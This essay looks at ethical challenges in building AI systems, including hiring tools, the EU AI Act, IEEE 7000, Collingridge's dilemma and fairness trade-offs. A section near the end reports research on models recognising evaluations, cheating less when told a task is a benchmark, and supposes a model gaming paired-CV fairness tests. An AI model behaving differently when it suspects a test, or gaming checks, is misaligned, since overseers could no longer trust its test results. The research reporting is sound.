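# Ethical challenges of AI in practice, as reported by the engineers who build it

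## What AI engineers do and what they are now asked to consider

AI engineers design, train, test, integrate and maintain systems that turn data into predictions, rankings, text or decisions. Researchers who study them often use the broader term "practitioners", which also includes designers and product managers. The systems affect people the engineers never meet, such as a job applicant whom a ranking tool puts at the bottom of a list. Professional bodies, standards organisations and legislators increasingly expect engineers to think about those people in advance. They usually express this expectation as a set of ethical principles, such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. These principles set general aims without providing a method for meeting them.

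This fits awkwardly with how engineers work, because they build to a requirement specification, the agreed list of what a system must do and how well. That list seldom includes the effects that matter to an applicant, and many of those effects appear only once the system is in use. *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI*, a report by the Association of Nordic Engineers and Irina Shklovski's team at the University of Copenhagen on a 2020 workshop with engineers, attributes the problem to three gaps. The translation gap is between social ideas and measurable terms, the implementation gap is between agreed principles and working methods, and the accountability gap is between a system's effects and anyone who clearly answers for them.

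### A hiring tool from problem statement to maintenance

The job-ranking tool is a useful example because almost every step in building it involves a decision about people that looks like a decision about software. The European Commission's guidance page *Employment* describes a typical one. It takes in CVs and data on skills, education and past placements, compares them with job descriptions or records of earlier hiring, and returns a score, a ranking (for example, a "top 5") or a label such as "high fit". Recruiters may override the result, but they rely mainly on it.

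Engineers rarely decide whether a tool should exist. Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, sort such decisions by level, using a care robot for the elderly as their example. Society and its legislators decide whether robots should do this work. Company management decides whether to build one and how to make money from it. A project team decides what the robot should be able to do and writes the requirements. The development team then decides how to build those features, within limits that others have set. Gogoll and colleagues call the scheme a stark simplification, but it helps explain the engineer's position, because the people who understand the technology best become involved after the big choices have been made. They add that an engineer who suspects that the levels above missed something serious has a duty to check whether they did.

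For the hiring tool, the problem statement might be "help recruiters find good candidates faster". A model can't learn "good", so the project team has to pick something measurable, such as whether past applicants were hired, stayed two years, or were rated highly by their managers. Each choice rewards a different kind of applicant. The two-year measure, for example, counts against people who left because they were badly treated. A product manager and an engineer may make the choice in one meeting, and afterwards the only record of it is a column name in a table.

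Engineers then decide which years of records to use, which fields to keep and what to do about missing entries. The records cover only people who applied and include outcomes only for those the company hired, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Using these records involves a value judgement about whether past hiring is evidence of merit or of habit. If the company mostly hired men, dropping the gender field is not enough, because other fields, such as a sports club or a career break, can also indicate gender.

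Training is the step engineers control most fully. The European Commission's edition of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines training data in Article 3 as the data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, the numbers in the model that the computer adjusts. Engineers use separate validation data to tune the learning process, and a third set, the testing data, to check performance independently before release. During training they also decide how heavily each kind of mistake counts. Passing over a strong applicant, who then loses a job, is more serious than taking up half an hour of a recruiter's time with a weak one. Keeping a standard setting that treats the two mistakes as equal is also a decision, though engineers may not remember making it.

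Engineers who test a tool must decide what to measure. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the company's past ratings imply that 300 of the men and 200 of the women are suitable. A tool that reproduces those ratings perfectly shortlists 30% of the men and 20% of the women. If the specification requires equal shares from a shortlist of the same size, the tool must take 250 from each group, leaving out 50 men who would have qualified on the ratings and adding 50 women who would not. Which shortlist is fair depends largely on whether the ratings were right, and testing the tool against those same ratings can't show that. If the specification doesn't include a measure of fairness, the person who writes the test has to choose one.

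At release, the work splits between what the AI Act calls the "provider", which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses it. The provider's team decides whether recruiters see a score, a ranked list or just five names. The employer, as the deployer, decides how far down the list its recruiters read. If they stop at five, the sixth applicant may be practically as good as the fifth but will never know about the cutoff.

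Engineers maintain the model for as long as it is in use. They fix faults, monitor performance and retrain it when jobs or applicants change. If they retrain it on the people it helped to select, its earlier selections influence its later ones. Engineers also have to decide what counts as a fault. A team that tracks only the time it takes to fill a vacancy will not notice if the tool passes over older applicants.

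### Written rules, learned models and the limit of the specification

An older hiring filter might contain a line that rejects anyone with less than three years' experience. A person wrote that rule, others can read it, and an applicant who objects can at least argue with it. With a learned model, engineers choose the data, the target and the learning method, and the computer calculates the model's parameters. There may be thousands or billions of these numbers, and none corresponds to a rule like "reject people with career breaks", even if the model behaves as though it had one. Engineers mostly learn how the model behaves by testing it. When they integrate a general-purpose model from another company, they may not even have chosen the training data.

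Explainability is a major concern in the field. It is the degree to which people can get the reasons they need for a system's output, and those needs differ. In hiring, for example, an engineer looking for a fault wants to know which inputs changed a score, a recruiter wants to know whether to trust the score in this case, and a rejected applicant wants a reason she can contest or act on. Engineers can choose a simpler model that people can follow, though it is sometimes less accurate. Or they can keep the complex model and use a second method to estimate which inputs mattered, though that estimate can be wrong. *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI* describes explainability as "an obligation, a challenge, and a design choice", and recommends testing and a human in the loop where full explanation isn't possible.

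A human in the loop is a person who reviews the system's output or makes the final decision. This safeguard is often weaker than it sounds. In another of the European Commission's examples, a tool runs background checks and flags some applicants as "high risk". Human review is formally part of the process, but employers may give flagged applicants lower priority or reject them before a caseworker opens the file. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Employment Spotlight*, similarly interprets the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that adding a human does not by itself take a hiring tool out of the law's high-risk class.

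The requirement specification comes from the older practice of working from written rules. For the ranking tool, it might require the system to read CVs in four languages, return a list within two seconds, and place in its top fifth 80% of the people whom recruiters eventually hire. An engineer can test each of these requirements, but can't test "treats applicants fairly" until someone replaces it with a number, and people disagree about what that number should be.

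An engineer's duty traditionally ended at the specification, for fairly sensible reasons. The client decides what it wants, and the engineer is responsible for whether the product matches. The specification also establishes when the job is finished and who is at fault if it goes wrong, and it protects engineers who deliver what was agreed. This works well as long as people can write down in advance most of what the system will do, which is harder with a learned model. The team can specify a score on a test set, but it can't list the behaviour that will produce the score.

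### How the expectation widened

The profession's own ethics have long asked engineers to do more than meet the specification. Under the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which the American-based computing societies ACM and IEEE-CS issued in 1999, engineers must try to understand specifications fully and ensure that they are well documented, satisfy the users' requirements and have the right people's approval. But clause 1.03 also forbids engineers to sign off software unless they have good grounds for thinking that it is safe, does what its specifications require and has passed suitable tests, and that it won't damage the environment or make people's lives worse or less private.

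Under other clauses of the code, engineers must disclose dangers to the appropriate persons or authorities, report significant social concerns they know of to the employer or client, and identify and address ethical issues in their projects. If colleagues seriously violate the code and talking to them is impossible, counter-productive or dangerous, the engineer should report the violation to the authorities. Managers may not punish anyone for raising ethical concerns, though this rule binds only those who accept the code and is separate from whistleblower law. Individual engineers have therefore had a duty to the public, on paper, for more than a quarter of a century. But the code doesn't give them a procedure, and it states that it is "not a simple ethical algorithm that generates ethical decisions".

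The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of those two societies, revised its general code in 2018 and addressed it to everyone who works in computing. Its preamble, which Gogoll and colleagues quote, calls on professionals to "reflect upon the wider impacts of their work". The code also mentions machine learning by name and requires extraordinary care in finding and reducing the risks of such systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, it must be reassessed frequently in use or not deployed. This is a big step for an individual, whose duty now continues after delivery and covers risks that no one has yet seen.

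IEEE, the engineers' professional body, published the first full edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, its guidance on autonomous and intelligent systems, in 2019 after a series of public drafts. It sets out eight general principles, including human rights, well-being, transparency, accountability and awareness of misuse, under which creators should guard against misuse of their systems. In the same year, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which contain seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, fairness and accountability, and a list of questions for teams to work through. Neither document is law. *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI* points out that both place a fair amount of responsibility on engineers for how systems turn out, including for aims such as societal well-being, over which an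 engineer on a development team has limited control.

Gogoll and colleagues cite a review of 84 AI ethics documents, 73 of which mention transparency. They doubt that this agreement helps much, because the documents differ on how to apply a shared term to a particular product. An engineer with a list of abstract, unranked values can pick the one that suits a decision, ignore the list, use it afterwards to justify what the team did anyway, or rely on gut feeling. Their argument is conceptual and does not show how often engineers do any of these things, but they also cite an experiment in which telling developers to consider the ACM code of ethics had no observed effect on their decisions.

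### From values to requirements: IEEE 7000

IEEE had started work in 2016 on something more like a method. The resulting standard, IEEE 7000-2021, sets out a process for translating ethical values into system requirements, so that engineers receive them in a form they already use. ISO and IEC adopted it the following year, and IEEE's page for *24748-7000-2022* (2022) lists it as an active standard. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain the steps in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*. Both belonged to the group that wrote the standard, Spiekermann as vice-chair, so theirs is an insiders' account.

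An organisation first has to commit time, money and its own leadership to the work. A "Value Lead", who knows both ethics and system design, guides the process, but everyone else remains responsible for ethics too. The team describes how and where people will use the system, and brings together a broad group of the people it affects. For the hiring tool, these might be recruiters, applicants and disability organisations. The group then works through three questions, each from a tradition in moral philosophy. What values would the system promote or harm if it were used at scale? How would it affect people's character over the long term? Which of the team's own principles, ones they would want society to keep, would it affect?

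The questions bring out many values. Across three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 on average, and a group of management students looking at a Viennese telemedicine start-up found 63 values its platform promoted and 54 distinct ways it could violate values. The results also depend on where the assessment starts. Students who read a standard list of principles before assessing a shop's customer-tracking system named privacy as its main ethical challenge. Others, who skipped the list and talked to elderly customers at the shop, found that helpfulness was the most important value and that the customers minded less about privacy if they got help in return.

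Next, the team groups the answers into core values and the qualities that serve or undermine them. Informed consent, for instance, is a quality of privacy. Stakeholders tend to miss things, so the team adds to each group from law and philosophy. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the groups against seven criteria, including whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation is using people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking. Data-protection rules can also move privacy back up the ranking if the shop's customers put helpfulness first.

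The team then turns each pair of core value and quality into an "ethical value requirement" and records it in a register, with testable thresholds where it can find them. From these requirements it derives ordinary system requirements. For the hiring tool, the value might be fairness and the quality a chance to explain a career break. The ethical value requirement would be that every applicant can add an explanation and that recruiters see it next to the score. The system requirements would be a text box and a place on the screen to show the explanation. Some requirements apply to the organisation rather than the software, such as employing enough recruiters to read the explanations. Others go through a risk analysis, in which the team looks at what could threaten the value and designs controls against those threats.

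For the individual engineer this is probably the most usable of the documents, since it turns a vague duty into lines that a colleague can check. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) states that use of an IEEE standard is "wholly voluntary", that following it does not amount to obeying the law, and that this one gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy. The team in the earlier example would still have to choose between the two shortlists, though it would at least know that it was choosing. The case studies show that the questions bring out many values, but not that people fare better under the finished systems. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), an earlier account of the method, acknowledged that the method's success was still unknown.

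### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act turns some of these expectations into law. Tools that rank job applicants count as high-risk under the Act, and fairly small design choices can change whether a tool falls into that class. According to the European Commission, a system that only sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database can be exempt from the high-risk rules because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the system also ranks applicants, the rules cover it, even though a product manager might regard ranking as a minor feature.

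Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and evaluate what could happen in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. A plausible example is an employer who uses a tool built for ranking applicants to decide whom to dismiss. The provider must also test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so engineers again need a requirement specification, which must now cover fundamental rights. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the article doesn't include a numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

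The duty covers only risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce. Under Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should describe in the instructions for use any foreseeable misuse that may create risks. They should not have to give the system extra training to deal with such misuse, though the recital encourages them to consider it. Providers may therefore be able to address much of this misuse with a warning in the manual.

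Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Those people must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the way the law divides responsibility between provider and deployer does not match the causes of this bias. This mismatch could arise with the hiring tool, because its engineers can put a warning next to the score, but the employer decides whether a recruiter has ten minutes or thirty seconds for each applicant.

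Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime after release. The reasons given in Recital 155 are that providers should learn from experience and correct faults in time, and that some systems keep learning in use. The 2018 ACM code expected much the same of the conscientious professional, but now a company has to organise it.

Most of this does not yet bind the makers of a hiring tool. As of December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the ban on certain practices applies, as do the rules for general-purpose models, the transparency rules and a duty concerning staff knowledge of AI. A further ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*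 (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators' reason was that the technical standards and national bodies that companies need in order to comply were late.

The monitoring duty in Article 72 probably has little practical force for a hiring tool before December 2027. The duty is in Chapter IX of the Act and the postponement covers only Chapter III, but Chapter III contains the high-risk classification and the requirements that monitoring is there to check. The Commission's template for monitoring plans is not due until September 2027. The Act will cover a high-risk tool already on the market before the new December 2027 date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether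 or not their design changes.

All these duties fall on providers and deployers, which are nearly always organisations. Individual engineers appear in the high-risk articles only indirectly, as the people who will run the tests, write the documentation and read the monitoring data. The law can't determine whether this gives them more say or just more paperwork.

### Can principles do the job?

Brent Mittelstadt, who works on the ethics of data and AI at Oxford, predicted much of this difficulty in 2019 in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*. He argued against taking comfort from the resemblance between lists of AI principles and the principles of medical ethics. Principles work tolerably well in medicine because of four conditions that AI development lacks. First, doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of loyalty, while AI developers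 mostly serve companies whose interests can diverge from those of users. Second, medicine has a long professional history that has given its norms some content. Third, it has tested methods for turning principles into practice. Fourth, doctors answer to licensing bodies and courts, which can impose career-ending sanctions. Without these conditions, he argued, agreement on principles hides disagreement about what they mean, and the hard part is "kicked down the road like the proverbial can", a line that Spiekermann and Winkler quote.

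Seven years on, his first point still seems to stand. The ranking tool's engineers have an employer, a paying client and an applicant whose interests conflict, and none of the documents gives them a duty to the applicant like a doctor's duty to a patient. IEEE 7000 brings applicants into the discussion, but executives help rank the values. Hospital doctors have employers and budgets too, so the contrast with medicine is surely less clean than the argument requires. Still, a doctor who puts the hospital's income before the patient breaks a rule that everyone recognises, while an engineer who puts the client's wishes before the applicant's has often just followed the specification.

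Professional norms have changed little, and some of the change has been backwards. Gogoll and colleagues observe that software engineers usually have no specific education in ethics. The European Union's AI Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the July 2026 amendment, it requires them only to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

Methods have improved more. IEEE 7000 directly addresses Mittelstadt's complaint and shows that a team can trace a line of software back to a value, but there is too little evidence about results to call it proven. The Act does not fill this gap either. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it leaves important normative decisions to developers and users, and gives no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. The technical standards that were supposed to help companies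 with such requirements are late.

Accountability has changed the most. Providers that break the high-risk rules will face fines, which they could not face under a list of principles alone. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of Mittelstadt, but hardly against his argument that principles needed something to back them up. The rules will apply to hiring tools from December 2027. They will hold the company to account but leave open how it treats an engineer who raises a problem.

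The evidence on how engineers view these issues varies considerably in what it can support. In group discussions and interviews, engineers describe their dilemmas in their own words, but the people who take part may not be typical. Surveys and reviews give a better idea of how common a concern is, but provide less detail. Experiments and workplace observation can show what engineers do rather than what they report doing. Incident reports record harms that came to light after release. Public letters, resignations and dismissals are vivid but probably unrepresentative, because they come from people who went outside the usual channels.

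## Why the ethical effects of an AI system are hard to foresee before it is used

Under professional codes and the AI Act, engineers are expected to anticipate harm, which assumes that harm is foreseeable. That assumption is doubtful for some kinds of harm, for reasons first described long before machine learning was used to rank job applicants.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the historian of science David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. In the early stages, nobody knows enough about the harm it may do to justify restricting it. By the time the harm is obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

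Even a careful team can be unaware of a technology's effects early on, because those effects haven't happened yet. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, points out that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as people turn it into products, use those products widely and build them into social and economic life.

Collingridge called the later difficulty entrenchment, meaning that other things have come to depend on the technology. While the hiring tool is a prototype, an engineer who doubts that "stayed two years" is a good measure of merit can swap it for another column in an afternoon. Three years later, the column is still as easy to change, but everything around it is harder to change, because the employer may have let go the people who used to read every CV, and the latest hiring records may describe only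 applicants the tool ranked near the top.

Collingridge's own cases included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. The warning signs he looked for were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The dilemma may apply less to most software, which has none of these features, and a company can withdraw a model overnight, unlike a power station. But staffing and habits can entrench a tool too, and the largest general-purpose models, with their data centres and training costs, look rather like Collingridge's cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes the policymaker's version as an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

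The dilemma is too simple in one respect. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, notes that a technology's early consequences may be poorly known, or known only to the people closely involved in developing it. Those people include engineers, so a company can be unaware of an effect that one of its own employees could have described.

### When the people or the setting change

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) gave the name "portability trap" to the common mistake of failing to see that a system designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, and machine learning encourages the habit because hiring, lending and bail decisions can all look like the same prediction problem. If a vendor trains a hiring tool on a software company's records and then sells it to a hospital, the code will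 still run. But a two-year gap in a CV, which was rare among the programmers, may be ordinary among nurses who have had children, so the tool may misjudge them.

Using an AI system on a different population can do harm even if the system works exactly as well as before. Suppose the specification for a medical screening model requires 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of people who have the condition) and 95% specificity (it doesn't flag 95% of those who don't). The team develops the model at a specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have the condition. A health service then uses it on the general public, among whom 2% do. For every 1,000 people screened at the clinic, the model would flag about 220, of whom 180 have the condition. For every 1,000 members of the public, it would flag about 67, of whom only 18 have it.

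| | Clinic (20% have it) | General public (2% have it) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Missed | 20 | 2 |
| People without the condition | 800 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 49 |
| All flags | 220 | 67 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 27% |

The model meets its specification in both settings, but its flags are probably right at the clinic and probably wrong among the general public. A group drawn from the public has only a tenth as many sick people for the model to find as a clinic group of the same size, and it has slightly more healthy people, 5% of whom the model wrongly flags.

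The share of flags that are right is called precision, and it depends on prevalence, the proportion of people who have the condition:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The system flags 90% of sick people and 5% of healthy people, so a flag multiplies the odds of illness by 18. At the clinic, a flag raises the odds from 1:4 to 18:4, but among the public it raises them only from 1:49 to 18:49. The specification determines the multiplier, but the starting odds depend on where people use the system and aren't in the specification.

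The example also favors the model by assuming that its sensitivity stays the same. Sensitivity would probably be lower among the general public, because patients at a specialist clinic often have a more advanced form of an illness, which is easier to detect. The model would then fall short of its specification, but nobody would know unless they tested it again.

### One system, two groups

Suppose these are two groups of people in the same city, and one system screens both. In each group, it misses 10% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy, so it passes a fairness test that compares error rates. Yet a flag is right 82% of the time in the high-prevalence group and 27% of the time in the low-prevalence group.

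That may not matter much if a flag only leads to a cheap and harmless second test. But suppose the "condition" is benefit fraud and a flag opens an investigation. In the low-prevalence group, 49 of the 67 people under investigation are innocent, compared with 40 of 220 in the other group. An investigator who works with both groups will find that 69% of flags (198 of 287) are right, although the rate is 27% in the low-prevalence group and 82% in the other.

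The team could try to make flags equally reliable in both groups. With sensitivity unchanged, it would have to cut the wrong flags in the low-prevalence group from 49 to 4, so that 18 of 22 flags were right, again 82%. But then the system would wrongly flag 5% of innocent people in the high-prevalence group and 0.4% in the low-prevalence group, so an innocent person in the high-prevalence group would be about 12 times as likely to face an investigation. In practice the team would probably do this by raising the score needed for a flag, which would also make the system miss more guilty people.

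Better engineering can reduce the conflict but rarely removes it. In 2017, in work on tools that American courts use to predict reoffending, Alexandra Chouldechova proved that a system can't have the same precision and the same error rates for two groups that differ in prevalence, except in special cases such as a system that never flags anyone wrongly. So somebody has to choose which kind of equality to give up. An engineer who specifies "equal error rates across groups" has already chosen to give up equal precision, possibly without realizing there was a choice.

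Estimates of prevalence usually come from records, which may be skewed. If officials have looked harder for fraud in one neighbourhood, its recorded rate will be higher even if fraud is no more common there.

### Outputs that become data

A system can also change the population it works on. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, and 10% of rented flats in each break the safety rules. Inspectors used to visit North more often, so 60% of the recorded violations are there. A model trained on these records recommends splitting the next 100 inspections in the same proportion. The 60 visits to North find six violations and the 40 visits to South find four, so North again has 60% of the recorded violations.

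An engineer who checks the model's forecast against this new data will find that they match exactly. Retraining the model won't help, because the new data repeat the old pattern. Landlords in North face 50% more inspections than landlords in South for the same behaviour, and tenants in South get less protection. The data don't show this because they leave out the flats nobody visited.

Collingridge described a similar pattern in energy planning and called it the hedging circle. According to Genus and Stirling, planners who expected demand to grow built more supply, consumers responded by using more, and the forecast came true. Building more then seemed to have been the safe choice.

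Feedback loops are hard to test for because test data are usually a snapshot, collected before the system has influenced anything. *Beyond Bias and Compliance* (Gilbert, Brożek and Brożek, 2023) makes this argument about social media. Engineers regularly retrain the algorithms that recommend content, so the loop between what people see and what they do next matters more than any one dataset, and a checklist applied to a fixed set of outputs will miss it. The paper is a company's pitch to executives and investors, so its criticism of rival products deserves some skepticism, but the argument about loops doesn't depend on the pitch.

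People also deliberately change their behavior in response to an AI system. Once applicants work out that the hiring tool gives higher scores to certain phrases, they will put those phrases in their CVs. Phrases that helped identify good candidates last year may then identify those who paid for a CV coach. An engineer can predict that something like this will happen, but it is harder to predict which phrases applicants will use and who will learn of them first.

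### Small error rates and large numbers

Testing can easily miss rare harms that affect many people once a system is widely used. If a team runs 3,000 varied test cases and sees no harmful result, it can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of harm is below 1 in 1,000, because at that rate a clean run that long would happen only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). But if the system then handles ten million cases, a rate just below 1 in 1,000 would still produce nearly 10,000 harmful results. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the team would need about three million clean tests, all resembling real use.

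Using one system at scale also repeats the same errors across many decisions. The formula behind the UK's 2020 exam grades, for example, affected a whole year group at once. Human decision-makers err too, but recruiters tend to make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one dislikes may do well with the next. If twenty employers license the same ranking tool, the applicant may get the same low score from all of them. Each employer's own test will show only one rejected candidate, which is not unusual, and no single employer has the data to see that the applicant can't find work anywhere.

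### Uses that nobody specified

A team writes a requirement specification for one purpose, and people then find other uses for the system. For example, an electricity company might build a model that predicts which customers will pay late, so that it can send them reminders. A wrong prediction means a customer gets a mildly annoying text message, so the engineers reasonably accept many errors. Two years later, another department uses the same score to decide whom to disconnect. The model still has the error rate that the engineers accepted for reminders, but its errors can now lead to customers losing their electricity.

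With older systems, this kind of reuse was an exception that somebody had to arrange. It is normal with general-purpose models, which are sold on their ability to do many different tasks. A recruiter can paste fifty CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best five. The team that trained the model did not choose a measure of merit for that job, decide how to weigh rejecting a good applicant against choosing a weak one, or test the result on applicants. An engineer who later builds the chatbot into a hiring product could do some of this work, but with limited information. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the safety report, notes that developers often withhold key information and that tests before deployment don't always predict real-world behaviour.

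General-purpose models now also act as agents, which carry out long tasks by running code and using websites. They can therefore take unexpected actions, as well as be used in unexpected ways. In 2026, for example, agents broke into outside companies' systems.

AI development is less orderly than it is usually described. Bennett (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the ethics of navigating ambiguity*, interviewed 23 AI practitioners and observed one at work in an industry laboratory. They described handling uncertainty with rules of thumb, intuition and improvisation, whereas common approaches to governing AI assume a predictable pipeline with easily described outputs. The study is small and doesn't measure how well anyone foresaw harm, but it suggests that a system's specification may be out of date before the system has users.

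### Models that recognise a test

The difficulties described so far would arise even with a completely passive model. Some recent language models add another, because they can often detect when they are being tested. Older ranking models cannot, but companies increasingly build products on language models, whose test results may show only how they behave when a situation looks like a test.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) explain in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* why "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem. A test is useful if a model's behaviour in it indicates how the model would behave in similar real situations, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently because of it. They distinguish clues in the environment, such as a simulated user who doesn't write like a person, from clues in the task itself. Engineers can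 make the environment more realistic. But many dangerous situations are rare or absent in current use, so a model that meets one has some reason to suspect a test however well the engineers build it.

Their results fit this distinction. They improved a tool that simulates coding work and asked models to tell its output from records of real use. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research still looked more like tests to every model that judged them. When it reasoned before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

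Those models date from late 2025. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where Souly and Kirk's team works, reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The 36% and 96% figures come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend.

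The evidence on whether models behave differently because they suspect a test is newer, and it is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose of the test raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it.

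*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that found the opposite pattern. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. It cheated in 7% when one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

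Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 connected internal signs that the model knew it was being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic reported how often this happened but hardly anything about the direction or size of its effect on behaviour. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice because engineers can't correct a test result without knowing which way it is off. If they knew that tests made a model look ten points better than it was, they could subtract ten points.

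In a standard fairness check on a hiring product, engineers give the model pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, one typical of men and one of women, and compare the scores. Real applications almost never come in identical pairs, so a language model could recognise the test. It could then score every pair equally and pass, but still treat real male and female applicants differently.

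### Foreseeable, but nobody looked

Even if all these mechanisms are real, "we couldn't have known" is arguably still a poor excuse in most cases. The team could have worked out the 27% with simple arithmetic after asking the customer for the prevalence among the people it planned to screen. If anyone had asked, an engineer could have simulated the loop between the inspectors and their records in a morning, because the loop is simple.

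Collingridge's own work supports this reply more than his dilemma suggests. As Genus and Stirling read him, knowledge about a class of similar decisions may prevent big mistakes even when nobody has operational knowledge of the new technology. A team building a hiring tool can know that a model trained on past choices tends to repeat them, because similar systems have done so, even though the team can't predict the tool's particular effects. *Artificial Canaries*, a book chapter on early warning signs in AI, goes further and rejects the idea that society should merely watch for "inevitable" impacts. It argues that people must find ways to hold developers accountable in order to prevent foreseeable harm. On this view, developers more often lack a reason to use foresight than the foresight itself.

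The history of lead gives the argument some support. Genus and Stirling recall the "Kehoe problem", Collingridge's term for a field of research that a few experts dominate. Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, and the limit for safe exposure that came to be based on his findings was wrong. He was also medical director of the company that sold the lead additive for petrol. Collingridge argued that unequal funding helps keep expert bias hidden, because interests that can't pay for research have fewer experts. The effects of lead on the body could have been found, but for a long time few people without a stake in lead had the money to study them.

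Hindsight makes this reply seem stronger than it is. After a harm, the one warning that came true stands out from the many that didn't. No start-up could thoroughly investigate all 54 of the value violations that students listed for the Viennese telemedicine platform, and if one that wasn't on the list then happened, someone would surely call it obvious. A harm therefore isn't foreseeable just because somebody could have imagined it. A fairer standard would depend on what information people could have had before release, how much time and money it would have taken to get, and whether the possible harm was serious enough to justify the effort.

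By that standard, a lot of the ignorance looks avoidable. It takes little effort to find out the prevalence where a customer will use a model, count errors separately for each group, or notice that nobody records what happens to rejected applicants. Running three million realistic tests takes far more time and money, which may be worth it for a medical device but would be absurd for a film recommender. A team could not have discovered some things on any budget, such as which phrases applicants would learn to copy or what new uses people would invent for a general-purpose model. But the team knows in advance that it doesn't know these things, and can at least release the system in a way that it can reverse.

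Questions about an AI system's effects that would take little effort to ask go unasked mostly because asking them is nobody's job. The vendor tests what the specification lists, the buyer assumes that the vendor has tested everything important, and an applicant affected by the system isn't a party to the contract. Inside the company, the relevant facts may be spread over several teams, which is part of what philosophers call the problem of many hands. The AI Act should eventually change this for high-risk systems because its risk-management duty requires providers to look for reasonably foreseeable risks. Theory can't establish how much of the harm from AI is avoidable.

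### What staged release and monitoring can repair

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct quickly and cheaply, rather than decisions that relied on better prediction. This meant keeping alternatives available, preferring options with low fixed costs and continuing to look for mistakes after the decision. Software engineers do something similar with staged release, in which a small share of users gets the system first and the team widens access only if nothing goes wrong. The team then monitors the system for as long as it is in use.

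This works rather well when the population changes. In the screening example, the flag rate is 5% plus 0.85 times the prevalence, so the model flags 22% of people at the clinic and 6.7% of the general public. An engineer who sees the flag rate drop can calculate from it a prevalence of 2% and a precision of 27%, before any diagnoses come in. The calculation holds only if sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, but a drop that large should make someone check. If the first stage covers 1,000 people, 49 get a false alarm, compared with 49,000 in a full launch to a million people.

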